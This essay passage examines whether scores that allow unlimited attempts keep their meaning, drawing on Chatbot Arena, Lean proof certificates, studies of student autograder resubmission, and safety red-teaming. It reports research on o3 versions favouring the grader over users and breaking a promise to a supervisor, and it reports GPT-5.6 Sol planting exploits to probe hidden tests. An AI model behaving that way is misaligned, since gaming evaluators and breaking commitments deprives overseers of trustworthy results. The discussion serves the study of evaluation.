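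Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' most important recommendation, to publish every variant's score permanently, or their suggested limit of about three variants at a time. Under the policy, it reports results for unreleased models privately to the developer. A developer can therefore still test ten variants at once, or many more one after another, and publish the best without a provisional mark.

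### From human votes to automated evaluators

Arena's scores come from people, so the size of the gains there is a poor guide to how much a developer could gain on a test suite or with a language-model judge. Choosing the best of many variants still raises scores on those evaluators, because the effect requires only that scores depend partly on chance.

Arena's remedy is harder to apply to a fixed benchmark, where much of the luck in a score comes from which questions were chosen. New votes on Arena come with new questions, but a benchmark's developers would have to write new tasks, which cost far more than votes from volunteers.

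The disputed 112 percent figure comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena is right that this doesn't measure human votes, so the result is more relevant to automated evaluators than to Arena itself. It shows that a developer with enough data resembling a benchmark's questions can double a model's score from a language-model judge without making the model much better at anything else.

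## Whether a score open to unlimited attempts can mean what it claims

Students, AI developers and AI agents have all raised their scores by trying again, on evaluators from essay engines to leaderboards. One could conclude that no score means much if people may try as often as they like. In steps, the argument is:

1. A score supports a claim about a construct only if it tracks that construct in the work people will actually submit.
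2. The evaluator accepts some work that doesn't deserve it.
3. The scored party is able to produce such work.
4. Given unlimited attempts and feedback, the scored party will produce it.
5. The score therefore comes to measure how much the scored party searched.

The opening premise is hard to dispute. Page fitted his weights to essays written for teachers, not for his program. But the premise's implications depend on which claim the score is supposed to support. If a student writes a correct sorting function on the fortieth try, it works as well as one written on the first, but it is much weaker evidence that the student can program.

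The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. A few undeserved passes don't make a score worthless, and if attempts are independent, making more of them doesn't change the share of one person's accepted answers that are right. The score loses its meaning when too many passes are undeserved, either because someone learns where the evaluator makes mistakes or because people without the ability keep trying until they pass.

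### Proof checkers

Some evaluators accept only work that deserves to pass. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, however plausible it looks, so barring a bug in the checker, it accepts no invalid proof of the stated theorem.

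If an evaluator's false acceptance rate is zero, every attempt it accepts is right, however rarely an attempt succeeds. A valid proof found once in a million attempts is still valid. If the rate is above zero, it has to be very small compared with the share of attempts that are valid, or accepted attempts won't be reliable. For example, if a faulty checker accepted one invalid proof in a million and valid proofs were equally rare, about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. An evaluator that is very accurate but not perfect is therefore of little use on the hardest problems, where nearly every attempt fails.

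The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was one of those hard problems. It concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the fewest edges one must walk along to get between its two most distant corners, which for a cube is 3. The conjecture, as described in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026), held that a single polynomial in *d* and *n* bounds the diameter of every *d*-dimensional polytope with *n* sides. In 2010, Kalai led an open group project that failed to prove or disprove it. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof, produced by one of its models, that constructs polytopes whose diameters outgrow every polynomial in *d* and *n*.

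In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports believing the result because it has a Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. Huiberts also didn't need to know how many times the model had failed. Nobody could sensibly trust a top score from e-rater without reading the essay.

A contest on algebraic laws shows how an organizer can use this property. According to Reservoir, the package index for Lean, the task is to decide whether one law implies another. For example, if *x* = *x* ∗ *y* holds for all *x* and *y*, then *x* = *x* ∗ *x* must hold, since *y* may be *x*. The converse is false. If *x* ∗ *y* means the larger of *x* and *y*, every number satisfies *x* = *x* ∗ *x*, but 0 ∗ 1 is 1, not 0.

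In the contest's first stage, models only had to answer yes or no, so a coin flip would be right half the time. In the second stage, each answer needs a certificate that Lean can check, either a proof or a finite counterexample like the one above. A model can still guess the answer, but it gets no credit without a valid certificate.

### What a certificate leaves open

Lean checks the statement that someone typed, which may not be the one they meant. Reservoir hosts a project that handles this well, a 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture limits how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof shows that for every *C* > 0 there are arbitrarily large *n* for which the number of pairs can exceed

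$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

One short file defines the count and states the theorem, with a placeholder where the proof should be. A separate program confirms that the library proves exactly this statement from three standard axioms, so a human only has to read the short file.

That reading still matters because if the file had said "for some *C*" instead of "for every *C*", Lean would have accepted a proof of a much weaker fact that Erdős established in 1946. Lean would have checked the proof correctly, but the formal statement would have been a bad proxy for the conjecture, and a model with unlimited attempts would probably find the easy proof first.

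A certificate also covers only its theorem. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have its smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to settle the conjecture. The accompanying papers state further results, including that there are infinitely many such spaces, but the certificate covers only the one counterexample. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a similar caution from OpenAI about its October release, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

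A correct theorem can also lack the practical meaning a reader might expect. The Hirsch conjecture interested people partly because of the simplex method, which in theory solves optimization problems by moving from corner to corner of a polytope. Huiberts points out that real software doesn't work that way, and reports an AI system's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

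The certificate doesn't measure the prover's ability. Suppose two models each spend $20 per attempt on a problem, and one succeeds once in ten attempts, the other once in ten thousand. The expected cost of a proof is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, which is $200 for the first model and $200,000 for the second, but both end up with the same certificate. For the Hirsch result, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI didn't disclose the computing time, the instructions the model received, or how much people steered it. The conjecture is false either way, but without those details readers can't tell how the model would do on the next problem with a given budget. Reservoir reports that the unit-distance project publishes a file on its use of resources, and more projects could do the same.

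Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems has another limit, which is openly acknowledged. It accepts any correct solution and isn't designed to measure whether a model's code is readable or reusable.

### Flaws within reach

Unlike proof checkers, evaluators of most constructs, such as good writing or useful advice, have no formal statement to check, so they will accept some bad work. The people being evaluated may or may not be able to produce that work. E-rater gave top scores to nonsense essays generated by the BABEL program, but no student could run BABEL in an exam hall. At Edgenuity, students could get credit by pasting the question into the answer box.

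A model in training can learn to exploit a flaw only if its outputs already do so occasionally, as Lyu and colleagues found. An automated search made the null model's reply to AlpacaEval much more effective. So a student with one attempt may be unable to exploit a flaw that a program could easily exploit by querying the evaluator ten thousand times. Requiring a judge to solve the problem before it compares answers leaves fewer flaws to find, though the judge's own errors remain.

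### Whether the scored party will look for them

A party that can exploit an evaluator may still choose not to. METR knew of only one person who had cheated on its tasks the way models did. Training may push models to exploit evaluators, since it rewards whatever the grader accepts.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this effect. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI. The effect is hard to detect because a model that does what its grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what users want whenever the grader rewards what users want.

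The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. For another copy, they reversed the preferences. They then measured how often each copy used double quotation marks and calculated

$$\Delta=\text{logit}\,R_1-\text{logit}\,R_2,\qquad \text{logit}\,R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

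Here *R*₁ is the rate when the grader prefers double marks, and *R*₂ is the rate when users do. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference rather than the users'. The logit scale keeps differences visible when a rate is already close to 0 or 1.

The researchers did this for three such habits of style and four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

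Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
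| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so 87 percent is roughly its normal rate. The larger effect is the drop to 9 percent when it believed the grader wanted honesty. How well a model like this behaves will depend on how good its evaluator is.

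The results concern versions of o3 that had no safety training, and they show what a model does when told what the grader rewards. Searching for unknown flaws goes a step further, and Højmark and colleagues cite a case of it. During METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, using its attempts to study the evaluator as the argument predicts. Still, cheating rates vary so much between models and tasks that one has to measure this behavior for each party.

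### Students who resubmit

The best defense of unlimited attempts is that people learn from them. RAND's *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems* says students rarely get substantive feedback on their writing or revise it repeatedly, because grading takes teachers so long. A program can respond immediately and as often as a student likes. Gradescope, a grading service, lets students submit code as many times as they want. If each attempt makes the student a better programmer, a rising score is what the teacher wants.

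There is some evidence that automated feedback helps students improve between attempts. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025), a study of adults learning to program at five community colleges, found that students who checked the autograder's feedback between two submissions were more likely to improve their score on the second. But diligent students may be more likely both to read feedback and to improve, and the improvement was in the score for the same program. For writing, *eRevise+RF* (2025) reports that a system that gives feedback on students' revisions helped young writers with argumentative essays. With an earlier version, students tried to follow the feedback, but their revisions often fell short.

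Other students edit by trial and error. Karavirta, Korhonen and Malmi (2006), in *On the use of resubmissions in automatic assessment systems*, grouped students by their resubmission habits and scores. Only a small minority were at risk of resubmitting inefficiently, and some of these seemed to think little between attempts. *Evaluation of Submission Limits and Regression Penalties to Improve Student Behavior* (2023), however, found that guessing was common among third-year students who were designing databases with unrestricted access to a grader. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so neither gives a rate that holds for students in general.

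Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues concluded in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY* that their software engineering students at the University of British Columbia were "learning the grader, not learning the concepts." Students worked in pairs, and the best score among all their submissions counted. The next term, the instructors deducted half of any drop in a team's score from its final grade, so a team that fell from 89 to 87 lost one point. They forgave each team's worst drop.

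| | No penalty, fall 2019 | Penalty, winter 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 163 | 137 |
| Average submissions per team | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Teams whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

With the penalty, submissions fell by about half, and 83 of the 241 students who answered a survey said they had tested their own code more. The median grade hardly moved, but the average fell by ten points, so the weaker teams must have done much worse. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that grades had been too high before, because teams could submit without risk. But the penalty may also have kept some teams from doing as well as they could. Twelve groups said they stopped at 90 to 95 percent to avoid the risk, and one waited so long that it missed the deadline.

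The study did not include a separate exam, which could have distinguished between these explanations. The instructors also dropped the marks for test coverage and a 12-hour wait between grade checks at the same time, and they gave students some basic tests to run themselves. The earlier term's submission count includes work that students uploaded only to share with their partners. The penalty probably did make students more careful, but the table doesn't show how much they learned.

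Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, used a separate test. They randomly assigned 199 US college students to one of two kinds of AI feedback on 13 exercises about instructional design. One group got the correct answer with an explanation after the first attempt. The other got encouragement and hints first, and the answer only if they kept struggling. Both groups could revise and resubmit.

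Students who had to keep trying with hints felt more encouraged than those given an explanation, but did worse on the final test. Students who made three or more submissions on more of the exercises also tended to score lower, but the number of submissions was not randomly assigned, so this may only show that weaker students need more attempts. The difference between the groups is better evidence that, in this case, an explanation taught students more than further attempts with hints did.

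### Practice and certification

The objection to unlimited attempts is much weaker when the score is only for practice. In Project Topeka (Digital Promise, *Topeka score analysis*, 2023), students received instant AI scores on their draft essays with advice on how to improve them, and teachers could allow unlimited resubmission. Students who pad a draft to raise its score mainly mislead themselves. Ernst (2025), in *The Effects of Automated Writing Evaluation Technology*, argues that such tools need different validation from final scoring, covering whether the feedback reflects good writing and how it affects students and teachers.

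Employers and universities that rely on a score as certification can't tell how the student got it. A high score for a padded essay, harmless in practice, then misrepresents the student's writing ability. The software engineering course had trouble because it used one score for both practice and certification. Students used the grader to find their mistakes, and their best result was also their grade. AI developers do the same when they train a model on a judge's verdicts and then report the judge's pass rate as evidence of progress.

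### Rules for submitting

An examiner who wants to certify something can change the rules without changing the evaluator.

| Rule | What it preserves | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| New questions for each attempt | A link between the score and questions the person hasn't seen | Tricks that work on any question |
| Less detailed feedback | The secrecy of the answers | Flaws that someone already knows about |
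| Delayed feedback | Time to think between attempts | Trial and error on a private copy of the evaluator |
| A cap on attempts | A limit on luck | A trick that works the first time |
| A penalty when the score falls | A reason to check one's own work | Tricks that only ever raise the score |
| Publishing the number of attempts | An estimate of ability per attempt | Attempts made in private or under another name |
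| Counting the first attempt | Evidence of ability before any feedback | Luck on the day |
| Counting the average | A score with less luck in it | Any flaw the person uses repeatedly |
| A final held-out check | Evidence of ability after practice | Errors in the check itself |

A multiple-choice quiz shows how much feedback matters. Suppose the quiz has ten questions with four options each, and a student who knows nothing must get all ten right.

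| Feedback after each attempt | Attempts the student needs |
|---|---|
| Which answers were right | At most 4 |
| How many answers were right | At most 22 |
| Only pass or fail | About 524,000 on average |
| Only pass or fail, with new questions each time | About 1,049,000 on average |

If the quiz marks each answer, the student can try each option in turn on all ten questions at once. If it gives only the total, the student starts by choosing the same option for every question, then changes one answer at a time to see whether the total goes up or down. After the first attempt, this takes at most two more per question, plus a final one to submit all the correct answers. If the quiz reports only pass or fail, the student has to try combinations of answers until one passes.

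Reporting only pass or fail gives a student with nine right answers the same "fail" as one with none, and no hint about what to study. A leaderboard can make a milder compromise by showing only clear improvements, as the Ladder does.

New questions also run out. If each attempt draws ten questions at random from a bank of 100, a student will have seen about 90 of them after 22 attempts. If the feedback includes the answers, the quiz by then mostly measures how well the student remembers them.

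Delaying feedback also has a drawback, though it may help some students. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) compared two years of the same course. In 2019, 952 students could get feedback on two set dates before the deadline. In 2020, 918 students got it instantly, but after two submissions of a task without penalty, each further one lost 10 percent of the marks, up to 70 percent. Average marks were nearly equal, at 86.8 and 88.7 percent.

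The researchers think set dates may be better for students at risk of failing, because the dates push them to start early. In 2019, at-risk students who first submitted in time for one of the two dates averaged around 70 percent, and those who submitted only at the end averaged 40. But students who start early are probably more motivated anyway, and half of the 2020 term was online because of the pandemic.

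On the midterm exam in the database course, the researchers randomly assigned each student either a limit on submissions or a penalty for falling scores. Both rules reduced trial and error by up to 85 percent, and students preferred the limit. The reductions are measured against a separate group of students with unrestricted use, so only the comparison between the two rules is randomized. *First Try, No (Autograder) Warm Up* (2023) reports that when an introductory course penalized extra submissions with lost points instead of lost time, more students got several of the exercises right on their first submission.

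In one University of Washington programming course, students may resubmit one assignment a week, only after receiving feedback on the original, and must describe what they changed. A student who understood the mistake can write this description more easily than one who was guessing.

Which attempt should count is a harder choice. Here are three invented students who each took six tests.

| Student | Scores in order | First | Average | Best | Likely score on a new, sound test |
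|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the subject | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 40 | 65 | 90 | 90 |
| Had one lucky day | 65, 58, 72, 90, 61, 44 | 65 | 65 | 90 | 65 |
| Found a flaw in the scorer | 40, 40, 40, 90, 90, 90 | 40 | 65 | 90 | 40 |

Only the new test separates all three students. Their best scores are the same, and so are their averages. Counting the first attempt puts the lucky student ahead of the one who went on to learn the subject. After forgiving the largest drop, the British Columbia penalty would take 12 points from the lucky student, but it would take nothing from the student who found the flaw, because that student's score never fell. Even in the full record, a sudden jump from 40 to 90 could mean either that the student found the flaw or that the student finally understood something.

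The final grading has to use new test cases. In Leinonen and colleagues' course, it used the same cases as the earlier feedback, so a program fitted to those cases would have kept its score.

Publishing the number of attempts takes little effort and is often useful. *Comparison of Three Programming Error Measures for Explaining Variability in CS1 Grades* (2024) points out that a final score leaves out how a student reached it, since the student may have refined the work with the grader's help. In *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026), students who could resubmit eventually earned at least partial credit on most tasks. But those who debugged repeatedly needed more submissions than those who asked an AI for help once, on both easy and hard tasks. A low count can therefore mislead too, because asking an AI once doesn't prove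 skill. For AI developers, the count is reliable only if they are honest about the attempts they made in private, as the dispute over Chatbot Arena showed.

### When many attempts belong in the test

In safety testing, testers try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as helping with a weapon, and the developer benefits if they fail. A real attacker can keep rewording a request and needs only one success. The test should therefore measure how the model behaves over many attempts, because scoring only the first would make the model look safer than it is.

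Suppose each attempt to attack a model has a 0.1 percent chance of success, independent of the others. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent over 100 attempts and 63 percent over 1,000. An attacker who learns from refusals will do better. If the model's weak points cover only a few kinds of request, an attacker who wants something else will do worse.

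A cap on attempts would limit the effect of luck on students' scores, but in a search for weaknesses it would help the developer hide one. The same logic applied to Wang and colleagues' benchmark audits. BenchJack could keep looking for exploits because the aim was to find out whether any existed, and one that works counts no matter how many attempts failed before it.

That holds only if the attack really worked. If a language-model judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless replies, 1,000 attempts on a perfectly safe model will produce at least one apparent success 63 percent of the time. Someone has to read the flagged replies, which is feasible because there are few of them.

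A test should allow as many attempts as real attackers can make. A company that closes accounts after a handful of suspicious requests limits each attacker to a few tries, unless the attacker keeps opening new accounts. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model themselves and keep trying for as long as they can pay for the computing.
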